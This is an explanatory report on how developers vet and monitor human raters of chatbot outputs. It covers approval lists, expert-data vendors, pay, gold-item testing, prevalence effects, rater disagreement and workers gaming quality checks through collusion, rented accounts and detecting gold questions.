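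Rizoiu and colleagues paid workers to label Reddit posts and comments as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, with eight workers labelling each item. In small trials, they raised the required approval rate from 96% to 98% and the required number of past tasks from 100 to 1,000. The stricter requirements seemed to help a little, as average agreement with the majority label rose from 71.6% to 74.8%, but each batch took about four days instead of less than one.

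After further adjustments, the researchers expected about 80% agreement. The first two full batches reached only 74.6% and 71.0%. Several of the busiest workers, who all met the stricter requirements, had labelled without reading, either at random or in a fixed pattern. When the researchers removed these workers' labels and had others redo the items, agreement rose to 86.6% and 90.8%.

To find unreliable raters, Rizoiu and colleagues flagged anyone who agreed with the majority of the other raters less than 25% of the time. But someone who picks one of three labels at random will agree about a third of the time, so over many items this rule misses most people who click at random. It does catch people who keep choosing a rare label.

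The researchers then made an approved list of workers who had labelled at least 20 items and matched the majority at least half the time. These requirements exclude most workers who click at random, but 78% of the items in the final dataset were labelled "neither", so a worker who always chose "neither" would easily qualify.

### Lists of approved workers

CloudResearch makes approved lists on a much larger scale. It looks at which workers many researchers have excluded from future studies, gives workers its own tests of attention and comprehension, and runs technical checks for problems such as repeat attempts from one device. It approved roughly 100,000 of about 165,000 workers and blocked the rest.

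Hauser and colleagues compared about 300 people from each of these groups with about 300 recruited under the usual requirements of a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks. One question asked how much participants would pay for a soft drink. The researchers treated any answer above $20 as implausible, and the highest answer was $780,000.

| Measure | Approved | Usual requirements | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
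| Reading questions correct, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Implausible price for a soft drink | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |

The differences are large, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. However, five of the six authors worked for CloudResearch, and the study used measures similar to those the company uses to vet workers. The study tested how people answer surveys, so it shows that approved workers read more carefully, but not that they can tell a good chatbot reply from a bad one. The average blocked worker still passed three of the four attention checks, so the list probably excludes some capable people.

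A developer can also choose a platform that vets its members. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks than those from Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics or a university's student pool.

These results support choosing people by their record, but not vetting them only once. CloudResearch assesses workers across many studies, and Amazon requires its Masters to keep passing statistical monitoring to stay on the list. A developer who recruits from such a list can do less testing because another company does it. This is easier for a small project than a large one, since Hauser and colleagues found fewer than 3,500 workers on the whole platform who had an approval rate of at least 99% and had completed 1,000 tasks.

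### What expert-data companies check

Developers increasingly buy work from companies that recruit and manage specialists. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages over $130 each. Outlier, a Scale AI platform, has more than 900,000 freelancers.

An applicant to Outlier described in the newsletter The Tynan Files what the company required for a job that paid slightly more than fast-food work. Applicants needed at least a bachelor's degree in a writing-related field from a "Top 50" university. They had to submit a CV, a cover letter, a LinkedIn profile and their university grades, agree to a background check, record or attend a short video interview, and pass an exam.

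Outlier keeps checking people after it accepts them. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about how the platform monitors its workers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers record workers' activity, including keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. It also reports that a research group found the data could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Workers must also submit identity documents and videos of their faces, and the complaints say the company repeats these checks without explanation.

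Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November. A source quoted by Eastern Eye said the monitoring is meant to ensure accurate pay. Identity checks also have a legitimate purpose, because people who buy approved accounts skip the vetting. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the sale of such accounts.

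Even accurate credentials are of little use in predicting how well experts will do if the company assigns them work outside their field. Down (2026), in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, reports that Outlier recruited people in fields such as medicine and physics, while workers on Scale AI projects described combing through Instagram accounts and transcribing pornographic soundtracks.

### The "Bulba Experts" programme

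Scale AI's work for Google shows what can happen when a company promises experts but does not verify who they are. In 2025 the magazine Inc. drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors to report on "Bulba Experts", a programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI. Landymore describes the report in detail in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

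The documents covered March 2023 to April 2024 and described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. A former manager who reviewed the work said clients asked for people with certain degrees, but that "there were no verification checks". The manager also recalled another team sending over 800 spammers at once. Some people Scale AI caught came back by disguising their location, and many were paid for worthless work. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a passage in which a former contributor said the company "had no authentication at the beginning".

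Supervisors responded by using a tool meant to detect AI-written text. Some memos also told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Kenya and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest workers along with the spammers.

Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents are good evidence that spammers got into the programme, but they don't show how much spam reached Google. The claims about vetting come from former contractors whom Inc. did not name.

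Supporters of selection can fairly say that Bulba did not test their approach, because Scale AI apparently skipped the selection. But a company under pressure to find thousands of specialists quickly has a strong reason to skip it. Scale AI's defence also depends on checks that caught bad work afterwards, and good selection is supposed to make such checks less necessary.

### How checks can cause bad work

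*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, sets out the workers' case. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a labour advocacy group, wrote it after surveying 160 US data workers and interviewing 15 of them.

- Only 14% said their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to remain in good standing. Half found the criteria somewhat unclear and 36% found them very unclear.
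- Thirty-one percent had been through a suspension, and 88% of those received no pay while it lasted.
- Fifty-three percent received no pay for taking tests to qualify for work.
- Sixty-nine percent had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short to do the work accurately.

The interviews suggest how such conditions could lower quality. One rater said that anyone who spends ten minutes on a task with a five-minute limit is paid for only five. For someone on $14 an hour, taking that extra time to read carefully would cut the real wage to $7. A worker on several platforms said that clients reject tasks without saying why, and asked how anyone could improve that way. A business specialist said a reviewer who did not know the subject had given them low marks.

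A former Outlier worker described a similar problem in red teaming, where testers had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. The better a model's defences are, the less likely a tester is to get paid for a thorough search. This payment rule encourages testers to reuse old attacks or report trivial slips as serious faults, and gives them no reason to record which attacks the model resisted.

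Employers have a reason to keep some of this secret, since telling spammers exactly how they were caught helps them avoid it next time. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker who had heard this explanation, objected that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". A company could publish its standards, explain suspensions and hear appeals while keeping its test items secret. In an experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues, workers drew more accurate boxes when they saw how they had done on gold items. This gives some support for openness about results, but not for ending testing.

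The survey is better evidence of how data workers see their conditions than of how those conditions affect the data. The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances, and they did not measure the quality of respondents' work. *Engineered Precarities* (2026), a report by Germany's development agency GIZ that drew on more than 35 expert interviews, also found that software used to manage data workers can bring harsh discipline, intrusive monitoring and uncertainty. Neither report compares similar workers under strict and relaxed supervision, which would be the most direct test of the claim.

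Rizoiu and colleagues' study shows that an unpaid test can drive workers away. Before turning to an approved list, they asked workers to label ten items without pay and required a score of at least 80%. When they also required a high approval rate, nobody completed any of the paid work. After they relaxed that requirement, 47 people took the test and 11 passed, but workers completed only 20 of the 1,600 paid tasks. Hakimi and colleagues, by contrast, paid their raters £9 an hour for both the test and the pilot.

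### Does higher pay buy better work?

Early studies of Mechanical Turk suggested that pay hardly affected the quality of answers. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites a study in which workers paid as little as one cent answered related questions on personality questionnaires about as consistently as people tested in person. Shimoni and Axelrod explain that consistency can mislead, because someone who gives much the same answer to every question without reading will appear very consistent, at least if the questionnaire has no reversed questions.

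Experiments that vary pay provide better evidence. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, paid workers different rates to put images in order and solve word puzzles. Workers who were paid more did more tasks, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not make them more careful.

Paying for good work can have a different effect from paying more for all work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for quality improved work on some tasks, such as proofreading, but not others. They concluded that bonuses help when extra effort leads to better answers. Paying more for harder items can fail even when effort matters. Hettiachchi and colleagues paid extra for crowded photographs, and scores fell.

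A higher flat rate therefore seems mainly to increase how much work people do, at least among those who have already agreed to do short tasks. Whether a good wage attracts more skilled people and persuades them to stay is still an open question, and it matters more to the labour critics' argument. Rizoiu and colleagues' trials show why a good wage might help. They paid about $8 an hour, and agreement was higher (84%) when they accepted only workers in the UK, who presumably knew more about Brexit. But too few UK workers took the job to finish the batch, so the researchers opened it to other countries. They didn't test whether better pay would have attracted more UK workers.

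## Does a good score on test items mean good judgment on real work?

Developers who use gold items, a qualifying set or a work sample must judge from a few dozen chosen items how raters will handle thousands of others. Raters may work differently once the test is over. The test items may also be easier than the real ones, or contain faults more often. Where people can reasonably dispute the answer key, a low score may show only that the rater disagrees with whoever wrote the key.

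### What people can do and what they usually do

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) compared records of how fast supermarket cashiers worked on ordinary shifts with their speed in a test, where they rang up a standard cart of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. The two speeds correlated only weakly, so a cashier who was fast in the test was not necessarily fast on the job. The researchers called the everyday speed typical performance and the test speed maximum performance.

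Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, list the conditions that bring out maximum performance. People know they are being evaluated, they have been told to try hard, and the assessment is short enough for them to stay focused. Nearly everyone tries hard under those conditions, so differences in scores mostly reflect ability. Over months of ordinary work, differences in performance also reflect how hard each person chooses to work.

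A qualification test meets all of these conditions. Hidden gold items come closer to measuring typical performance, because the rater doesn't know which items are scored and the developer can collect results for months.

Klehe and Latham tested the distinction on 167 business students, who rated one another's teamwork. Tests of knowledge and skill predicted teamwork both over a whole term and during a five-day period of maximum-performance conditions. Measures of motivation, from interviews about the students' past and intended choices, predicted only the whole-term ratings. The interviews covered just 79 students. Five days is also a long time to sustain maximum effort, so a twenty-minute test might differ from everyday work more than the five-day period did.

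*The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, a 2012 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.42 between how well people perform at their best and how well they perform day to day, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, about 64% of people who are above average at their best are also above average day to day, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The figure is uncertain. Sackett had warned in 2007 that few studies measured both in comparable ways.

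### How well hiring tests predict job performance

Researchers usually express the validity of a hiring test as the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review became a standard source for these figures. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated them in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), and most fell. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists both the old and new estimates. The last column below converts each new estimate into the chance that someone with an above-average score is an above-average worker, again assuming bell curves.

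| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that an above-average scorer is an above-average worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

A later analysis lowered the figure for ability tests again, to 0.23.

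Part of the fall comes from newer data, and the rest from a correction that earlier researchers had applied too widely. An employer can measure job performance only among the people it hires. If it hires only high scorers, their scores cover a narrow range, and the correlation with performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Analysts therefore adjust the correlation upwards. When an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the adjustment raises the correlation by about two thirds.

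But about 80% of the studies tested people who were already in the job and whose employers had chosen them in some other way. Choosing people on another measure barely narrows the range of test scores. Even if that measure correlates 0.5 with the test, the scores keep at least 90% of their original spread unless the employer is extremely selective. Earlier analysts still applied the large adjustment to all the studies. The large adjustment raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to about 0.42, while the small one raises it to at most about 0.28. Some selection researchers reply that leaving the adjustment out of most studies makes the new estimates too low.

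Validity also varies between workplaces. In about a tenth of settings, the validity of a structured interview is probably below 0.18, and that of a work sample below 0.21. A developer that cannot check its own results might therefore reasonably prefer the work sample, despite its lower average validity. Combining methods also helps. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across every possible combination of one to five common methods.

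These figures describe jobs in general, and performance at rating chatbot replies may be easier or harder to predict. They still suggest that an entry test like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT improves the odds of hiring a good rater but doesn't guarantee it. A structured interview may predict job performance well because it can cover motivation as well as skill. In earlier work by Klehe and Latham, two kinds of structured interview predicted typical performance better than maximum performance.

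### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even a rater who keeps trying may do worse on real work if faults are rarer there than in the test. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in images that resembled baggage X-rays, and varied how often a target was present.

| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

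How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater could become good at catching insults, which turn up daily, but miss a dangerous drug interaction that turns up once a month.

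The effect seems to have several causes. People may stop searching sooner, or become less willing to call a doubtful item a target. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they sometimes get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. In that case, letting them correct their last answer recovers some of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

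These experiments used images, so the size of the effect for written replies is uncertain. But a rater who has just passed 200 harmless replies in a row has the same reasons to speed up or think about something else.

### Radiologists in the clinic and in a test

The closest comparison between test conditions and real expert work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 100 mammograms with known answers, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Spreading them over nine months kept cancers to about 1% of cases, up from about 0.3%. Nine months after that period ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a test session of about three hours.

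| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the test session, all six readers found seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the signs were visible.

The difference in healthy cases flagged could be chance, but its direction is consistent with the radiologists flagging cases more readily in the test. If that were the only change, under the standard statistical model of such decisions, they would have had to flag about 42% of healthy cases to catch 88% of the cancers, but they flagged 27%. They may also have been better at telling cancers from healthy cases in the test, although 50 cases of each kind are too few to be sure.

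The clinic and the test session differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists believed they were treating real patients in the clinic and knew that the test session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since it should have been stronger in the clinic, where the radiologists missed more cancers.

The study measured radiologists as a group, but a developer usually wants to compare individuals. Each radiologist saw about eight of the inserted cases, far too few to show whether those who scored best in the test also did best in the clinic. Soh and colleagues compared individual readers' test scores with their clinical records in Australia, and concluded in 2013 that test sets describe clinical reporting reasonably well. But in 2008 Gur and colleagues had found that radiologists did better in the clinic than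 when they reread the same mammograms in a laboratory, so a test score can understate as well as overstate how well someone does real work.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have used a version of hidden gold items for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener reports or misses the threat, the system reveals that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to work.

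*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. The researchers then asked 51 screeners there to rate how realistic 600 of the images looked. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% looked physically wrong, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common when the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

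A screener can find a gun on top of a purse without much searching, so the 88% probably overstates how many well-hidden weapons screeners would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests of US checkpoints, which also covered body scanners and pat-downs, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 88%. The size of the gap is still a reason to check results from inserted images against another kind of test.

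Such scores are also useful only if someone collects them. The US government's auditor, GAO (2016), recommended that airports submit their complete projection results to a national database and that the agency in charge analyse them.

### When gold items are easier or more often faulty than the work

Suppose a rater catches 93% of unsafe gold items in a quiz where half the items are unsafe, and then judges 10,000 real replies, of which 100 (1%) are unsafe. At the quiz's miss rate, the rater would miss seven of those 100. If the miss rate rises as it did in the 2005 experiment, the rater would miss 30.

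If every gold set matched the real mix, a rater who always answered "safe" would pass. The developer can instead start with a balanced quiz and then add unsafe gold items slowly, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. But measuring a catch rate of about 70% to within ten points takes roughly 80 unsafe gold items. If one reply in every 100 is an unsafe gold item, each rater has to judge about 8,000 replies first. Pooling all the raters' results gives an answer much sooner, but only for the team as a whole.

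Another option is to raise the share of faults so that raters stay alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 students who looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. A target appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, whether in one block or scattered among the rest, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In earlier experiments, bursts of trials in which targets were common had also reduced misses but had increased false alarms.

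The benefit depended on what the extra trials contained. In a second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O, and improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested that they looked more readily towards shapes resembling that letter, but didn't inspect more of the display. If this holds for text, gold items full of slurs will make raters quicker to spot slurs but do little to help them spot incorrect notice periods. The gold scores will then overstate how well raters catch everything else. The extra items also take up time that could be spent on getting a second opinion. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people did not catch more targets when known cases were inserted than when two people screened each image.

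A short test made up of easy gold items can also miss differences in ability that matter on difficult work, and often does. Suppose two raters have abilities of 1 and 2 in the GLAD model, which predicts accuracy from a rater's ability and an item's difficulty. On easy gold items (β = 3), they are right 95% and nearly 100% of the time, and the weaker rater has a 62% chance of getting ten out of ten. On difficult real items (β = 0.5), they are right 62% and 73% of the time, a difference of about one reply in nine.

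Developers have a good reason to choose easy items, however, since competent people often disagree about the hardest replies.

### When disagreement carries information

Aroyo and Welty argued against a single answer key in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), rejecting the assumptions that every item has one correct answer and that disagreement is a sign of bad work. Raters may disagree because one is careless, because the item is ambiguous, or because the categories overlap. If people can't agree whether a sentence says a drug "treats" or "prevents" a disease, the sentence may be vague, or the developer may have defined the two labels badly. More detailed instructions can hide the problem by making raters agree.

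On this view, a developer should keep every rater's answer. The DICES dataset does this and also records the raters' gender, age and race. The 350 safety conversations on which Fleisig and colleagues tested spam filters come from this dataset. A majority vote would lose some of this information. In an invented example, 100 people rate two jokes about an ethnic group that 20 of them belong to.

| Raters who called the joke unsafe | Joke A | Joke B |
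|---|---|---|
| Outside the group (80 people) | 24 | 14 |
| In the group (20 people) | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The majority calls both jokes safe by the same margin. Joke A divides people in much the same way inside and outside the group, but 80% of the group objects to joke B. If the developer used joke B as a gold item with "safe" as the correct answer, 16 of the group's 20 members would be marked wrong. A few such items in a qualification test could screen out most of the people who recognise this kind of harm.

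Google DeepMind researchers built the red teaming method in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) around this idea. In 8,360 conversations, 225 red teamers tried to make a chatbot break a particular rule, which varied by conversation. When the target was hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group, members of that group normally judged the result. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs.

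Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave another rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

To test the effect of matching, they also collected ratings from people outside the targeted group:

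| Rule | Members who said the chatbot broke it | Outsiders who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

The difference for stereotypes could be due to chance. For the two rules combined, members gave this verdict in 45% of cases, while the paper gives two different figures for outsiders, 30% and 39%. The 39% figure fits the results for each rule better, so the gap is probably about six points.

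In their written reasons, members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass unchallenged, and to accept a reply because it contained a refusal or disclaimer. Each group could therefore notice things the other overlooked.

The experiment had no independent answer key, so it doesn't establish that group members judged more accurately. Weidinger and colleagues prefer members' judgments partly because members know the insults used against them, and partly because they have the strongest claim to decide what offends them. Someone could accept the first reason and still think a safety policy should give everyone's view equal weight. Red teamers who targeted their own group were also about as successful as those who targeted another, with no significant difference between them.

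### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

Some disagreement is still error, as when a rater misjudges whether a one-month notice period is correct under a given law. The reasons STAR raters gave for their ratings revealed mistakes and unclear rules as well as real differences of view. Some raters disagreed because they had read the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. Others thought the chatbot was not to blame if the red teamer had tricked it.

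One way to separate careless answers from settled ones is to give a rater the same item again after a few weeks. Suppose two raters answer yes or no, and each has a settled view of every item but sometimes slips. Let w be the share of items on which a rater contradicts their own earlier answer, and b the share on which the two raters disagree with each other. If both slip equally often and at random, the share of items on which their settled views differ is

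d = (b − w) / (1 − 2w)

OpenAI's InstructGPT raters disagreed about 27% of the time. If such raters contradicted themselves on 10% of repeated items, their settled views would differ on about 21% of items, and the developer would need to find out why. If they contradicted themselves on 25%, their settled views would differ on only 4%, and nearly all the disagreement would be noise. Raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, so enough time has to pass before an item is repeated for them to forget it.

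A rater with a false belief about tenancy law will give the same wrong answer when they rate the same item twice. Written reasons can expose the false belief. If the rater writes "the reply gives the right notice period", someone can check that claim. A rater who writes "the period is wrong, but the tenant mainly needed reassurance" has seen the error and weighed it differently. Arbitration of the kind used in STAR relies on written reasons, because they let a third person compare the raters' arguments as well as their scores. Weidinger and colleagues thought the arbitrators' explanations were thoughtful, but did not measure whether arbitration made the final ratings more accurate. People can also invent a reason after reaching a verdict, and a fluent writer can make a weak judgment sound sensible.

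Gold items on which informed people agree provide another check. A rater who passes them but disagrees with colleagues on other items is less likely to be careless. The developer must take care in choosing the experts who write the key, because if they all share a background, joke B may look like a clear case to all of them.

The checks work better together. Applied to the four raters who all approved the incorrect tenancy reply, they would tend to give these results:

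| Why the rater approved the reply | Same item again | Written reason | Clear gold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the law | Same answer | Contains a factual error | Fails those on tenancy law |
| Stopped reading | Answer may change | Vague, or ignores the end of the reply | Fails some of any kind |
| Put tone ahead of detail | Same answer | Admits the error and explains the choice | Passes |
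| Wanted to spoil the data | Either | Invented | Fails, unless the rater recognises them |

A developer can keep two sets of test items. One set contains clear cases, where a wrong answer is hard to defend, so it is fair to use the results to decide who needs training or should leave. The other includes difficult and disputed cases as often as they occur in real work. The developer can use it to learn how far to trust the ratings, without failing anyone for their answers.

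## Can workers recognise or rehearse the tests?

If raters know which items are tests, they can answer those carefully and click through the rest, so their scores don't measure the quality of their ordinary work. Workers can also practise on leaked items or pay for an account that has already passed. Organisations have defences against all of this, but most are expensive and some harm honest workers.

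### Passing the quiz and coasting

The simplest tactic is to take care during the entry quiz and hurry afterwards. Hidden gold items should reveal this, but later if the platform averages the results with the quiz score. Suppose one item in ten is gold, the pass mark is 70%, and a worker gets all ten quiz items right and then guesses on two-choice items. On average, the worker's score stays at 70% or above for another 15 gold items, during which the worker also guesses on 135 ordinary ones. A platform that counts only recent gold items will notice sooner.

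Another tactic is always to choose the commonest answer, which works only if the developer hasn't balanced the answers in the test.

Retaking a test under a new account raises the chance of passing even for someone who learns nothing from earlier attempts. Someone guessing at random has a 17% chance of getting at least 7 out of 10 on a two-choice quiz, but a 61% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. With 40 items and the same 70% pass mark, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is only 4%. Extra accounts also give one person extra votes. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that one person with many accounts can make careful workers on the same task look wrong, and may evade detection by recognising the gold items.

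Workers also share information, often for good reasons. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes forums where crowd workers recommend tasks and compare pay. People can also pass on test answers there. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, found social networks where people trade advice on getting into paid surveys.

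A worker can already know a test item without meaning to cheat. *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) found that some crowd workers had seen common creativity tests in earlier studies. This is most damaging for puzzles that depend on a single insight, because a worker who remembers the solution no longer has to work it out.

### Bought and rented accounts

Someone who can't pass a test, or who lives where the pay is low, can buy or rent an approved account. AlgorithmWatch followed this trade through Facebook and WhatsApp groups offering accounts on Outlier, Prolific and other platforms. Outlier sets pay by country, so an account registered in Canada can earn much more than one in India. When a reporter advertised for someone to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings, several people in Kenya replied. One said the owner of a Canadian account paid 50%. Another, who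 claimed to manage a team, said Outlier had blocked 40 of their accounts.

Some sellers are swindlers. A reporter paid $100 for an Outlier account, but the seller then demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. The investigation shows that a market exists, but not how many accounts are sold. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity before giving access to work, monitors behaviour for signs of fraud and deactivates suspicious accounts.

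Interviews are open to the same abuse. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of an online marketplace for small jobs, found eight offers to pay people to create accounts in bulk and four to pay them to impersonate someone. One client offered a software engineer $60 an hour to take another person's place in job interviews and daily meetings.

When someone rents an account, the test score, degree and work history belong to the owner, but the renter does the rating. The renter may be good at the work, but a developer that thinks it has hired a housing lawyer could be getting tenancy-law ratings from someone who has never studied law.

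### Agreeing on the answers

Raters can defeat a majority vote by giving the same answers, and they may do it to save effort rather than to spoil the data. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) examines ratings that a large e-commerce company collected from 123 people on 20 tasks. Thirty-six of them later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 people. Typically, one member of a group did the rating and the others copied it, making small changes to hide the copying. The researchers warn that the sample contains more collusion than usual, since the company knew of none in the rest of its data from the same surveys.

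When workers copy ratings, one person's opinion is counted several times. If the person who did the work for a group of 11 disliked a product, its average rating would fall, and the raters would seem to agree more than they did.

To find copied ratings, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues looked for pairs of people whose ratings differed from each item's average in similar ways. This works for opinions, because independent people usually differ, but on questions with a right answer it could flag the best workers, because careful raters will also match. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) states that collusion is impossible to detect without known answers, and proposes occasional checks by a costly but accurate source. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021) point out in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that most methods for inferring correct labels are also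 vulnerable to collusion.

Assigning items at random makes collusion harder to organize. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) recommends giving any two workers some items in common and some different ones, chosen at random, so that a group can't plan its answers around a shared list. Random assignment works best with a large workforce. If 10 of 1,000 workers collude and three random workers rate each item, the colluders will hold a majority on about 3 items in 10,000. If 100 collude, they will hold a majority on nearly 3 in 100. On a project with six raters, any two who collude will often be assigned the same item.

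### Why a small gold set is recognisable

Workers can still recognise gold items that look exactly like ordinary ones, because gold items appear more often. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) first showed how a group of workers could exploit this in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, and they tested the idea more fully in a 2020 paper.

One hypothetical job has 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones, and runs on the default settings of a commercial platform. Three workers answer each ordinary question. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions, then sees pages with nine ordinary questions and one gold one. If each worker completes three pages after the quiz, the job needs about 222 workers, who answer gold questions nearly 2,900 times. So each gold question appears about 29 times, and each ordinary question only three times. A worker can't notice this alone, because the platform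 never shows anyone the same gold question twice, but workers could notice it by pooling their records.

Recent AI projects show the same pattern. When Kaskov and colleagues had people check generated images, gold images made up about 2% of the collection but 10% of the tasks assigned, so a typical gold image came up about five times as often as an ordinary one.

Checco and colleagues designed a browser add-on that would pool workers' counts of repeated questions and mark the questions most likely to be gold, without supplying answers. In a simplified model of the job with 100 gold questions, it would identify a gold question more than 99.9% of the time once 50 workers had used it.

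### The two simulations

Checco and colleagues tested the idea on the logs of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. One log held 29,594 judgments by 336 workers, and the other held 76,183 judgments by 230 workers. The researchers replayed the logs as if every worker had used the add-on, answered only the questions it marked, and guessed on any gold question it missed. Until the add-on had enough data to mark anything, the simulated workers behaved as the real ones had.

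| | Smaller job | Larger job |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that were gold | 12.4%, or 4.4% after the researchers removed some | 4.3% |
| Answers per ordinary question | 10, or 4 after the researchers removed some | 5 |
| Accuracy on gold questions | Stayed above the 70% pass mark | Stayed above the 70% pass mark, but fell by 4% |
| Working time after the early phase | One fifth of the original in some versions | About half of the original |

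The time fell to a fifth when the smaller job had either fewer gold questions or fewer answers per ordinary question. Workers then needed to answer only about two of the ten questions on each page. The developer would have seen passing scores while most of the ordinary answers were worthless.

The add-on recognises gold questions more slowly when a job has more of them, because each one repeats less often. In the simplified model, if workers answer about 30 questions each and gold questions make up more than 16% of the job, the add-on recognises fewer than one in five of them after a quarter of the work. But experts have to write the extra questions, and Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the crowd work.

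The simulations assume that every worker colludes, which makes the attack look much stronger than it would usually be. If only 10% took part, they would finish the job knowing at most what a full group would know a tenth of the way through, and they would save almost no time. Checco and colleagues also left open whether workers would choose to use such a tool. The attack is most worrying for a developer whose workers already share a forum or chat group.

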